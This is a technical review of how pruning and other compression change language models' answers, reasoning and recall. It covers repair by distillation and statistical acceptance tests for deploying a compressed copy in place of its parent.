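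### The same question, open and multiple choice

A multiple-choice test can hide damage to open answers because it supplies the right answer as an option. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues asked the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. They pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda, calibrated on 128 passages of web text, and tested it on TyDiQA, a multilingual question set. Each prompt contained a passage with the answer. In the open version, the model wrote a short answer by greedy decoding. In the multiple-choice version, a program compared the probabilities the model gave to four options.

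Wen and colleagues then took the questions that the parent had answered correctly in both multiple-choice and open form. The copy still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% of them in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Accuracy on open questions fell by 21.3 points in Swahili but by only 1.1 points in English, where gains on other questions probably offset most of the losses.

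The difference between formats appears in more than one model. Across all languages, the share was 28.1% for Qwen3-8B, 38.7% for Mistral-7B and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini. Calibrating on text in nine languages instead of English improved accuracy in both formats but narrowed the gap between them only from 43.8 to 43.6 points.

Part of the difference may arise because Wen and colleagues took the wrong options from the answers to other questions. The right answer was therefore probably often the only option that appeared in the passage, and a model could pick it by matching words without understanding the question. Replacing the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer hardly changed the result (26.5% of answers became multiple-choice-only, compared with 27.2%), but this doesn't stop a model from matching words to the passage. Wrong options from the same passage would make a stricter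 test.

If a test uses only questions that the parent model answered correctly in both formats, even a small disturbance to the model will make some of its open answers wrong, because a written answer can fail in more ways than a choice among four. The study did not test a slightly perturbed parent, which would show how much of the 28.1% to expect without pruning.

### Where the lost answer went

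To measure how close the pruned copy came to the right answer when it gave a wrong one, Wen and colleagues ranked all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary by the probability the copy gave them at the start of its answer. For answers that had become multiple-choice-only, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5. For questions the parent had already failed, the median was 17.

Greedy decoding never picks the third or fourth token, but other methods can. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Wen and colleagues tried both on 100 questions in each of nine languages, and counted a question as recovered if the right answer appeared anywhere in the results:

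| Method | Parent (%) | Copy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 46.9 | 37.8 |
| Any of 10 sampled answers | 57.0 | 56.3 |

Greedy accuracy fell by 9.1 points, while accuracy with five-way beam search fell by 2.9. The share of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples fell by only 0.7 points. Sampling ten answers doesn't give a user a working repair, though, because someone has to know which one is right.

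Over five repetitions, sampling recovered 31.4% of the answers that the copy got wrong under greedy decoding, but only 19.5% of those that the parent got wrong. The parent also failed many of the questions that the copy failed, so the recovery rate for questions that only the copy failed is probably higher than 31.4%.

A worked example in the prompt helped too. Wen and colleagues added one passage with a question and its answer, in the same language, and measured how far the copy's accuracy was below the parent's:

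| Language | Gap without an example (points) | Gap with one example (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The example may have helped the pruned model recover the answer, or it may only have shown the model what form of answer to give. Either way, a pruned model that does badly without an example may do nearly as well as the original model when given one, so the test prompts should match those the application will use.

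Bengali is the exception. For half its answers, the copy could still pick the right option in multiple choice but could no longer produce the answer itself. One example closed little of this gap, and sampling recovered only 12% of the copy's failures, compared with 59% in Swahili. If the Bengali answers still ranked just below the copy's top choice, sampling should have found more of them. Picking the right option may therefore be weak evidence that a model can still produce an answer.

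In the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights, pruning reduced multiple-choice accuracy by at most 2%, while open answers got clearly worse. In the smaller Qwen3 models, down to 0.6 billion weights, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as open-answer accuracy, so the damage showed in either format. This pattern doesn't hold for all models, since Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B but had a larger gap between the two formats.

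### Reasoning that doesn't finish

Reasoning models write long working before they answer, which gives a changed token much more text to affect. Nguyen and colleagues pruned six of them with SparseGPT and tested them on mathematics and programming. Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens, and an answer counted only if the model ended its reasoning and stated one. This table covers a 7-billion-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on difficult MATH500 problems that its parent had solved:

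| Sparsity | Still right (%) | Unfinished (%) | Finished but wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 93.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 91.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 77.8 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 25.6 | 67.5 | 7.0 |

From 50% to 60% sparsity, the share of unfinished answers more than quadruples, while the share of finished but wrong answers barely changes. That second share is already about 5% at 10% sparsity, so much of it may be noise, because the models sampled their answers at random and a parent that solved a problem once won't solve it every time. Running the parent again on the same problems would show how much of the 5% to expect without pruning.

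Nguyen and colleagues conclude that moderate pruning mostly damages the ability to stop, not the ability to reason. Their results on programming problems fit this conclusion less well. Of the problems the 7B parent had solved, the share that the pruned copy finished but got wrong rose from about 9% at 10% sparsity to 24% at 50% and 27% at 60%. Among finished programs, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 48.1%. On AIME-25, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the share of finished but wrong answers was 28% at 60% sparsity, as large as the share of unfinished ones.

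At 60% sparsity, the 7B copy stated the right result as a conclusion in 41.4% of its unfinished MATH500 answers, typically after about 2,100 tokens, then kept writing until it reached the limit. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that giving credit for these answers would raise accuracy from 70.2% to 75.2%, recovering a third of the loss from the parent's 85.1%. But 21.8% of the copy's answers were unfinished, and 41.4% of those is 9% of all answers, so crediting them would recover 9 points, or three-fifths of the loss. Their lower estimate may use a stricter rule for detecting an answer. For the 14-billion-weight model, the same two calculations give 2.4 and 7.8 points of a 20.8-point loss, so most of its decline has some other cause.

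On AIME-25, Nguyen and colleagues let the unfinished texts continue to 65,536 tokens, but this produced few right answers. At 50% sparsity, 36 of the 7B copy's 51 unfinished texts then ended, but only two had the right answer. At 60%, 10 of 68 ended, none with the right answer. Of the unpruned parent's 24 unfinished texts, 20 ended, and none was right either. At least on a test this hard, texts seem to run past the limit mostly on problems that the model wouldn't have solved anyway.

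### Why replay misses the failure

Nguyen and colleagues fed the pruned copy correct texts written by its parent and checked whether it would stop where the parent had. On MATH500, the 7B copy gave the end-of-reasoning marker an average probability of 0.996 at 50% sparsity, 0.924 at 60% and 0.040 at 70%. So up to 60% sparsity, the copy still responds correctly to a finished piece of reasoning, but it often fails to produce one when it writes freely.

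Another model, OpenThinker3-7B, shows that replaying the original model's text can be misleading. A copy pruned to 70% sparsity still gave the stopping marker a probability of 0.58 at the right place in the original's MATH500 texts. But when the copy generated its own text, 99% of its attempts at problems the original had solved never finished.

Repetition is part of the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues measured the ratio of the probability of repeating the previous paragraph to that of the parent's actual next paragraph, using the first 32 tokens of each. For the 7B parent on AIME-25, the natural log of this ratio averaged −15.3. It rose to −9.6 at 60% sparsity and −5.0 at 70%. That total rise corresponds to a roughly 30,000-fold increase in the ratio, but a ratio of $e^{-5}$ is still below 1%. The ratio also tends to rise in any copy that has moved away from its parent, whether or not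 it is prone to loops, because such a copy tends to give the parent's wording a lower probability.

They then let the copies continue freely from a point where the parent's text had already established the answer. They counted a paragraph as repetitive if it and an earlier paragraph shared at least half of all the eight-word sequences in the two together. On AIME-25, the chance that a repetitive paragraph followed a new one rose from 2.6% in the 7B parent to 6.4% at 60% sparsity. The chance that a repetitive paragraph followed another repetitive one rose from 2.9% to 32.7%. However, the 2.9% is based on only about 35 repetitive paragraphs, and on MATH500 the same chance rose less, from 15.7% to 32.5%.

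These averages don't explain endless loops by themselves. If each repetitive paragraph is followed by another with probability 0.327, a run of them lasts $1/(1-0.327) \approx 1.5$ paragraphs on average, which is much too short to fill 16,384 tokens. Either a minority of texts have far more persistent loops, or the rule misses a lot of repetition, such as a phrase that recurs within one long paragraph. Reporting the longest loop in each text would be more useful than reporting the average.

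Longer texts can also cancel the time saved by pruning. Among continuations of MATH500 texts that finished, the 7B copy's median length rose 49%, from 1,577 tokens at 40% sparsity to 2,353 at 60%. A copy that produces each token 1.4 times as fast would still take longer to complete an answer that is 49% longer. Time per finished answer is therefore a better measure of speed than time per token.

### Making the model stop

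If failure to stop causes some of the errors, making the pruned copy stop should recover some of the accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues collected continuations of the same text and averaged a layer's activations separately for those that finished and those that didn't. They used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction, which they added to the activations at every token during generation, without changing any weights. They built one direction per model and chose its strength for each sparsity on separate problems.

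Here are their results for the 7B model at 60% sparsity, together with two simpler remedies:

| Model and remedy | MATH500, finished (%) | MATH500, accuracy (%) | Programming, accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 98.3 | 85.1 | 59.2 |
| Copy, no remedy | 78.2 | 70.2 | 14.7 |
| Copy, long repeated phrases blocked | 80.9 | 69.3 | 14.7 |
| Copy, answer forced after 8,192 tokens | – | 75.0 | 16.3 |
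| Copy, steering | 88.5 | 73.7 | 19.5 |

Steering recovers 3.5 of the 14.9 points lost on MATH500, and cutting off the reasoning and asking for the answer recovers more. On programming, nearly 40 points stay lost under every remedy, which again suggests that pruning damaged more than the ability to stop. Steering also raises the unpruned parent's score on MATH500, from 85.1% to 86.3%, so not all of its benefit comes from undoing the effects of pruning.

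At 60% sparsity, steering turned 36.1% of the pruned 7B model's unfinished answers into right ones, compared with 17.1% for a rerun without steering that used a different random seed. Across the three model sizes tested, the figure for steering ranged from 25.8% to 44.2%. Of the answers that were finished but wrong, steering corrected 31.2% and the rerun 31.9%, so steering did no better on them than a second attempt. Because the rerun didn't change the model, its corrections also show how much chance affects these tests.

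### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The questions in *The Benchmark Illusion* come with a passage that contains the answer, so they test reading more than memory. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested the two separately. They pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT and looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the parents' average:

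| What the model has to do | Test | Highest sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall a fact from training | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Recall a fact from training | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Find the answer in a supplied passage | TriviaQA, shorter passages | 50% |
| Find the answer in a supplied passage | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Follow a passage that contradicts a known fact | DisentQA | 70% |

The 5% is relative, so a model that scored 60% before pruning could fall to 57%. The last row most clearly separates recall from reading, because the passage contains an invented answer that the model can't have learned in training. One pruned model scored 9.7% higher on this test than it had before pruning, perhaps because its weaker memory of the true fact interfered less with its use of the passage. At 60% to 70% sparsity, the models could also still learn simple classification rules from examples in the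 prompt.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas one smaller mechanism can process whatever is in the prompt. In one 13-billion-weight model, pruning the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) harmed factual recall much more than pruning the attention layers, with each pruned to 60%. But smaller models trained from scratch showed the same difference between recalling facts and reading them from the prompt, so it isn't specific to pruning. The practical lesson for a pruned assistant is to supply documents with the question, and to test it separately with and without them.

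Wu and colleagues found that facts about little-known subjects survived pruning at a higher rate than facts about better-known ones. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in pruned classifiers of chest X-rays, which lost rare diseases first. The test used PopQA, which groups factual questions by how well known their subjects are. After about 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's layers were removed, the pruned model got wrong 19.1% of the questions about little-known subjects that the original had answered correctly. For moderately and well-known subjects, the losses were 38% to 40%. When the researchers instead kept two weights in every four or four in every eight, little-known facts again survived at a higher rate than average, by 23 to 40 percentage points.

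A pruned model can lose a larger share of its accuracy on famous subjects than on obscure ones and still know the famous ones better. If accuracy falls from 50% to 30% on famous subjects and from 10% to 8% on obscure ones, the model keeps 60% of its original accuracy on famous subjects and 80% on obscure ones, but it is still far more accurate on the famous ones. Wu and colleagues found that models remained most accurate on well-known subjects unless compression had ruined the model altogether.

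Guessing may explain part of the pattern. A model can sometimes infer a person's country from their name without having learned anything about that person, and such guesses may survive pruning better than specific facts do. The model gets few answers about obscure subjects right, so if many of those are guesses, the survival rate for that group will look high. The pattern was also less consistent on a second dataset, Head-to-Tail, so an engineer shouldn't assume that either common or rare facts will survive pruning.

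### Memorised text

Word-for-word recall is a more demanding test than factual recall. Besides removing the 729 attention heads that GPT-2-XL didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro pruned two Pythia models and, as a control, removed the same number of heads at random. Each memorised passage here provides 32 tokens as a prompt and 32 to reproduce:

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity | Passages reproduced |
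| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2-XL | None | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729, chosen | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729, random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396, chosen | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396, random | 18.30 | 4,326 |

Removing random heads suppresses about as much memorised text as removing the chosen heads, but it badly damages the model. Removing the chosen heads improves perplexity, so a general loss of ability can't fully explain the suppression. However, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's language performance only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, so the improvement may not carry over to other writing.

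The 20,000 passages in the Pythia-2.8B test were chosen because the parent model can reproduce them. The number reproduced can therefore only fall after pruning, and even a mild disturbance to the model would lower it. The number that a slightly perturbed parent reproduces from the same set would be a fairer baseline than 20,000.

*Pruning as a Defense* (2025), an earlier study, also found that models reproduce less memorised text as pruning increases. Pruning all layers reduced memorisation most but raised perplexity more than pruning only the deeper layers did.

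Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that random sampling, longer prompts or deliberate attacks might still extract memorised text after pruning. Their GPT-2-XL results give some reason to suspect longer prompts. When the model had 16 tokens as a prompt and 16 to reproduce, 5.6% of the memorised passages survived pruning. With 50 of each, 23% survived, even though the model had to get more tokens right. A longer prompt may bring back text in GPT-2-XL that a short one doesn't, though the two sets of passages differ and Pythia-2.8B showed no such increase.

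### Erased, ranked lower or never reached

Saying that a pruned model has "forgotten" something can refer to three different failures. The information may be erased, so that no prompt or decoding method recovers it. It may be ranked lower, as in the open questions where the right first token fell to third or fourth place. Or the model may never reach a final answer, as when a reasoning model generates the right result and then loops until it runs out of tokens.

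In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) tried to determine whether compression erases knowledge or merely displaces it. They compressed two models of about 7 billion weights each, then compared repairing them by training a small set of extra weights with training only a prompt, made of numbers placed before the input. They reasoned that a prompt should be enough to recover displaced knowledge, while erased knowledge would require new weights. The prompt did about as well as the extra weights, so they concluded that compression displaces knowledge.

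That conclusion has little support for pruning. The best repairs to pruned models raised average accuracy over nine tasks by only 0.37%, compared with about 1% for quantized models. When two repair methods both recover almost nothing, comparing them can't show whether the missing knowledge is still there. A trained prompt may also add information, since Hoang and colleagues trained theirs on 41 million tokens of text.

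Unpruned models also hold facts that ordinary questions don't bring out. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a method that learns changes to the prompt to recover such facts. On an unmodified GPT-2-XL, it raised factual recall from 21.7% to between 23.4% and 47.0%, depending on the version of the method. Recovering facts from a pruned copy this way therefore doesn't show that pruning hid them. The engineer has to apply the method to the unpruned parent as well, as Wen and colleagues did with sampling, and see whether the copy gains more.

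A pruned model may also fail a knowledge test because it can no longer follow instructions. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed whole units from language models and found that the ability to follow instructions collapsed well before knowledge or reasoning. They attribute much of the loss on subject tests to a general inability to respond coherently to the prompt. In that case, a history question would test whether the model can still answer questions at all, rather than what it knows about history.

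To sort the failures, an engineer can take the questions that only the parent answered correctly and rerun the copy on them with a worked example, with ten samples, and with the reasoning cut off early. Any answer that returns wasn't erased, while the rest may have been, though a better prompt could still recover them. All three failures look the same to a user who asks once and reads the first answer. But someone who prunes a model to remove private text needs erasure, because text that has only dropped from the model's first choice to its fourth can still come up if someone samples a few more times.

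## Reducing the differences and deciding whether to deploy

Engineers usually repair a pruned network by training it further on the right answers. This restores much of the lost accuracy but brings back few of the parent's answers. The earlier results for BERT with 45% of its attention heads removed are an example. Xu and colleagues also attacked each version with TextFooler, a program that replaces words in a text to make the model change its prediction. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that remained, and all figures are percentages:

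| Version of BERT | Accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 84.5 | 100 | 100 | 8.1 |
| Pruned | 80.9 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 9.1 |
| Pruned, trained on labels | 83.2 | 89.1 | 85.5 | 7.2 |
| Pruned, distilled | 84.2 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 8.3 |
| Pruned, distilled, rounded to 8 bits | 80.8 | 89.6 | 86.3 | 38.4 |

Training on labels recovered 64% of the lost accuracy but removed only 11% of the changed predictions. Distillation recovered 92% of the lost accuracy and removed 45% of the changed predictions.

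Label training also left the copy slightly easier to attack than its parent, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They credit 8-bit rounding with a large gain in robustness, but the attack made about as many queries as before (90.9 against 90.5). A much harder search would probably have taken more queries, so rounding may simply have disrupted the search. Testing the rounded copy on the texts that fooled the unrounded one would help show whether it did.

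### Why labels don't restore agreement

Let $p$ be the parent's probabilities, $q$ the copy's, and $y$ the label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The two kinds of training change the copy's class scores in the direction opposite to these gradients:

$$\text{labels: } q - y \qquad\qquad \text{distillation: } q - p$$

Suppose the copy matches its parent, with 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for dog. Distillation doesn't change the copy, because $q - p$ is zero. If the label is "cat", label training raises the score for cat and lowers the other two, which moves the copy away from its parent. If the label is "fox", label training pushes the copy towards answering "fox" instead of "cat". These changes partly cancel over a large dataset, but the label loss does not favour the parent's solution over another that fits the labels equally well.

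Xu and colleagues also divided the scores by 10 before computing the probabilities for distillation. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, but after the division they give 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. The copy then learns much more about how the parent ranks the less likely classes.

### Distilling language models

Recent work on quantization shows the same effect in a much larger model. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, rounded a language model with 49 billion weights to 4 bits and retrained it on about 0.3 billion tokens. Cross-entropy here is the logarithm of perplexity on held-out text:

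| Version | Cross-entropy | KL divergence from parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 0.408 | 0 |
| 4-bit, trained on labels | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| 4-bit, distilled | 0.416 | 0.004 |

The label-trained copy's divergence from the parent is almost 80 times the distilled copy's, even though the label-trained copy appears perfectly repaired when judged by cross-entropy. Under Felicio's square-root rule, it would have about nine times as many changed predictions as the distilled copy, although Felicio didn't test the rule on distilled models.

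Label training can even reduce accuracy if the labels no longer describe what the parent does. Xin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model that had learned mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. On the AIME-25 mathematics competition, the parent scored 63.5% and the rounded copy 58.7%. Training on labels from before the reinforcement learning lowered the copy's score to 46.1%, while distillation raised it to 62.0%. Distilling on programming text alone gave the same 62.0%. On another model, which had gone through only one stage of fine-tuning, label training did as well as distillation. (Xin and colleagues picked the best of ten versions of each retrained copy by its benchmark scores, so these scores are probably slightly higher than new questions would give.)

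Pruned models are harder to repair. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of Qwen3-8B's weights by deleting the channels with the lowest Wanda scores. They trained the pruned model on answers written by the original, then distilled it on answers it wrote itself. Its average score over six tests fell from 51.3% to 9.7% after pruning, then rose to 33.8% after the first stage of training and 35.5% after the second.

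They also ranked the tokens in the parent's answers by KL divergence just after pruning. The fifth with the highest divergence accounted for more than 80% of the total. On those tokens, the mean KL fell from 2.110 to 0.705 after the first stage of training and 0.627 after the second, still nearly three times that of the next fifth. The copy therefore remains far from its parent on a minority of tokens. These may be tokens where the parent is unsure and any retrained model would diverge most. Retraining the parent in the same way without pruning would show how much of the 0.627 to expect from retraining alone.

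Distilling on the copy's own text works poorly when the copy falls into repetitive loops, a problem that *ShortOPD* describes. The parent, shown the same loop, also gives a high probability to continuing it, so the divergence is almost zero and training does little to push the copy out of the loop. Low divergence on the copy's text therefore doesn't prove that the repair worked. An engineer should also measure divergence on the parent's text and count how many of the copy's answers finish.

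Labels can still help at high sparsity. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) finds that distillation alone works about as well as training on labels when 15% of a model is removed, but worse when more is removed. Combining labels with distillation of the parent's internal activations worked best. These results are for task performance, so the combination may not produce the copy closest to the parent.

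The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Forward KL, the usual choice, strongly penalises a copy for assigning very low probability to answers that are plausible under the parent, whereas reverse KL mainly penalises it for assigning high probability to answers that are unlikely under the parent. If the parent assigns three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and the copy assigns them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, forward KL is 1.37 and reverse KL is 0.60. Forward KL is safer if a system uses the model's confidence. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model cut from 11 to 7 billion weights and credits forward KL with preserving its calibration. Matching the parent's probabilities exactly would guarantee that calibration is preserved, but a low average KL doesn't, so calibration needs its own test.

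### Choosing what to remove, and how much

Choosing more carefully which units to remove can help more than retraining for longer. Huang and colleagues freeze the weights and train only the gates on attention heads and channels. They use 30 million tokens, and the training target includes the parent's probabilities. With 20% of units removed, LLaMA-2-7B scored 64.8%, against 66.6% for the parent. A method that picks units by a fixed rule reached 63.0% after training on 120 million tokens. Most of this advantage comes from learning the gates. In a separate test on LLaMA-7B, adding the parent's probabilities to the target raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

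The calibration text affects which abilities survive. Jiang and colleagues prune a trial copy, measure how much each token's prediction changes, and give the most affected tokens more weight when they choose the channels again. If $d_t$ is the KL at token $t$ of an answer, its weight is

$$w_t = \frac{d_t}{\sum_s d_s}$$

With Wanda's score, this raised Qwen3-8B's final accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 41.7% to 48.5%, while the parent scored 61.4%. But the ordinary version was calibrated on prompts alone and the new one on the parent's full answers, so the different calibration text may explain part of the gain. Instruction following got worse in all eight combinations of model and pruning method. An engineer should calibrate on text that resembles the real task, then test the abilities that this text doesn't cover.

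Even a different random calibration sample from the same text can change which method looks best. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two quantization methods using five calibration samples. The better method changed with the sample in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. An acceptance test therefore applies only to the copy tested, and a model pruned again with a new sample needs a new test.

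The simplest way to keep a pruned network's behaviour closer to its parent's is to remove less. Huang and colleagues' LLaMA-7B lost 1.8 points of accuracy with 20% of units removed and 9.9 points with 50% removed. On a consumer graphics card, these two copies handled 1.36 and 2.20 times as many requests per second as the parent. On a faster data-centre processor, removing half the units from a 13-billion-weight model made it only 1.42 times as fast. It makes sense to measure the speed first and remove only as much as the application needs.

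If memory is the problem, quantization is usually a better first choice than pruning. A copy with half its weights removed needs about 9 bits per original weight, 8 for the remaining 16-bit values and 1 to record which positions are empty. Simple 4-bit rounding needs about 4.25 bits. Felicio found a median KL of 0.108 for 4-bit rounding, while most pruned copies were above 0.1, so rounding did similar damage with less than half the memory. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a distilled 8-bit BERT had a label loyalty of 94.0%, slightly above the pruned copy's 93.3%, and its speed-up on a CPU was 1.8-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the pruned copy.

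Removing whole units is still useful when computing time is the limit, and it can be combined with quantization. But rounding the distilled BERT to 8 bits reduced its label loyalty from 93.3% to 89.6%, so the comparison with the parent has to come after the last compression step. It also has to come after any remedy for gaps between groups, errors on corrupted images or endless reasoning, since each remedy can change other answers.

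### Whether closer copies are possible

Present one-shot methods may keep more weights than a close copy needs. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measure how far new weights $\theta$ move a network's outputs from those of the original weights $\theta_*$ on $n$ inputs:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{x} \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_*}(x) \rVert^2$$

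They then look for the directions in which a change to the weights affects the outputs most. A direction can combine many weights, for example by raising one while lowering another. Their measure is the number of leading directions needed to recover the network's performance to within a set tolerance.

In the main experiment, a fixed network with ten hidden units generated the data, and networks with 3 to 20 hidden units learned to imitate it. Up to ten units, each extra unit added about 10.8 necessary directions. Beyond ten, each extra unit added only 1.7, despite bringing 21 new weights, but the number of weights that three one-shot pruning methods had to keep continued to rise. The extra redundancy seems to lie in combinations of weights, so deleting single weights or units can't easily remove it.

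Part of the problem was that the surviving weights stayed fixed. When Matveev and colleagues refitted the output layer by least squares after each removal, the methods kept fewer weights, and the number kept when removing whole units stopped rising with network size. All three methods still kept more weights than the number of directions needed when the directions are chosen in the best order.

Using these directions is not yet a better way to compress a network. The largest network has 430 weights, so storing 100 directions would take 43,000 numbers. On handwritten digits, larger networks needed more directions, and the highest target was 92% accuracy, below the 95% to 97% that the networks scored. These results are a good reason to adjust the surviving weights after pruning, but they don't show how much closer a pruned language model could get to its parent.

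### Two standards for accepting a copy

Before testing, a team has to decide whether it needs a drop-in replacement for the original model or just a good model. The two standards need different tests, as Felicio's two copies of Gemma show. Both copies differed from the original by about the same amount, but one was much more accurate than the other.

| | Drop-in replacement | Model judged on its own merits |
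| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | The parent's outputs | Right answers and users' needs |
| An error that the copy corrects | A change to review | An improvement |
| Main limit | Changed answers above the noise floor | Lost accuracy and harmful errors |
| Usual repair | Distillation | Labels, distillation or both |
| Alternatives to compare | The parent, or a less compressed copy | Any model that fits the device |

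A smaller unpruned model belongs in the comparison only under the second standard. It would probably do worse than a pruned copy under the first because it would change far more answers, even if it were more accurate.

### The acceptance test

Suppose an energy company uses a language model to send customers' messages to the right department, and wants to replace it with a pruned copy. The worst mistake is to send a report of a gas leak to billing. The company could test the copy in this order:

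1. State the use. List the decisions that depend on the model, choose one of the two standards, and define which changes would cause harm.
2. Fix the procedure. Freeze the copy, the prompts, the decoding settings and the program that reads the answers. Singh found that changing only this program moved an unchanged model's score on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%.
3. Measure the noise floor. Run the parent twice on the same messages and count the changes. If the copy had further training, also retrain the parent on the same schedule without pruning.
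4. Set the limits before seeing the copy's results. The company might allow changes on up to 2% of all messages beyond the noise floor, harmful flips on up to 1% of gas-leak reports, and a loss of up to one point of accuracy.
5. Test on messages that played no part in pruning, repair or choosing between copies. Report results separately for each language and type of customer, and include misspelled messages and other altered inputs.
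6. Run the real task. For a trial period, let both models process live messages but act only on the parent's answers. Have staff review the disagreements, and record response times and unfinished outputs.

Teams often skip the fourth step. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had set a numerical margin in advance. Limiting the net change in accuracy isn't enough for a drop-in replacement. Among 1,707 comparisons of quantized models with their originals, 145 had exactly equal scores, but 128 of those still contained flips.

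If the copy fails and the team repairs it, the next test needs new messages. Otherwise the team may choose a copy that happens to do well on one set.

### How many items to test

If the true rate of change is $p$, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

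If a test finds no changes among 60 items, the true rate of change could still be about 5%, and with 300 items it could still be about 1%. The items must also be a random sample of the cases that matter. Three hundred rewordings of ten gas-leak reports give less assurance than 300 separate reports.

Requiring zero changes also rejects many good copies. If the true rate of harmful flips is 0.2%, well within a 1% limit, a copy has only a 55% chance of getting through 300 items without one. A larger test can allow a few flips and still rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence:

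| Harmful flips allowed | Items needed | Chance that a copy with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The company has to choose a row before the test begins, because adding items until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the confidence level. Separate limits for ten customer groups would require that many items from each group.

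For net accuracy, Singh recommends an equivalence test, which passes only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the chosen margin. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that two models are equally accurate, because a small test may miss a real loss. In the earlier example with 420 losses and 380 gains among 10,000 items, the interval runs from −0.87 to +0.07 points, so the copy passes with a margin of one point but fails with a margin of half a point.

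The number of items depends on the flip rate $r$ and the margin $m$. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, r}{m^2} \approx \frac{8.56\, r}{m^2}$$

With 8% flips and a margin of one point, that is about 6,850 items. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives only a 60% chance of passing, because the interval can miss the margin on either side. Singh's counts do give an 80% chance if the team only wants to rule out a loss, as it would for a model judged on its own merits. The table shows both counts for a margin of two points, using the median flip rates in Singh's data:

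| Benchmark | Flip rate (%) | Items to rule out a loss | Items to rule out a change either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 4.8 | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7 | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0 | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0 | 1,855 | 2,570 |

Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. If the copy really loses one point, it is only one point from the limit, so either test needs about four times as many items as the table gives for ruling out a loss, or roughly 8,700 for MMLU. The flip rates come from quantized models, so a team with a pruned copy should first estimate its own rate from a small trial.

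### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A team may accept a compressed copy that makes some mistakes if people check its doubtful answers. It could run a second compressed copy and refer a question to a person when the two disagree. Khan and Allan Kevin T tested this on two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. For each model, an 8-bit copy answered multiple-choice questions and a 6-bit copy processed the same questions. The disagreement score was one minus the probability that the 6-bit copy assigned to the 8-bit copy's answer.

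They compared this with two alternatives. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely the 8-bit copy spreads its probability over the options and needs no second run. The other method asks the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order. This table converts their results into the number of errors caught if the 200 most doubtful of 1,000 questions go to a person:

| How to choose the 200 questions | Smaller model, 504 errors | Larger model, 321 errors |
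| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 101 | 64 |
| Entropy | 134 | 121 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 134 | 124 |
| Reordered options | 151 | 136 |

Using a second copy adds almost nothing to entropy, which takes no extra computation. Reordering the options works better but still misses most errors. A badly damaged second copy can be misleading. With a 3-bit copy of the smaller model, a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because the output of a nearly random copy differs most from confident answers.

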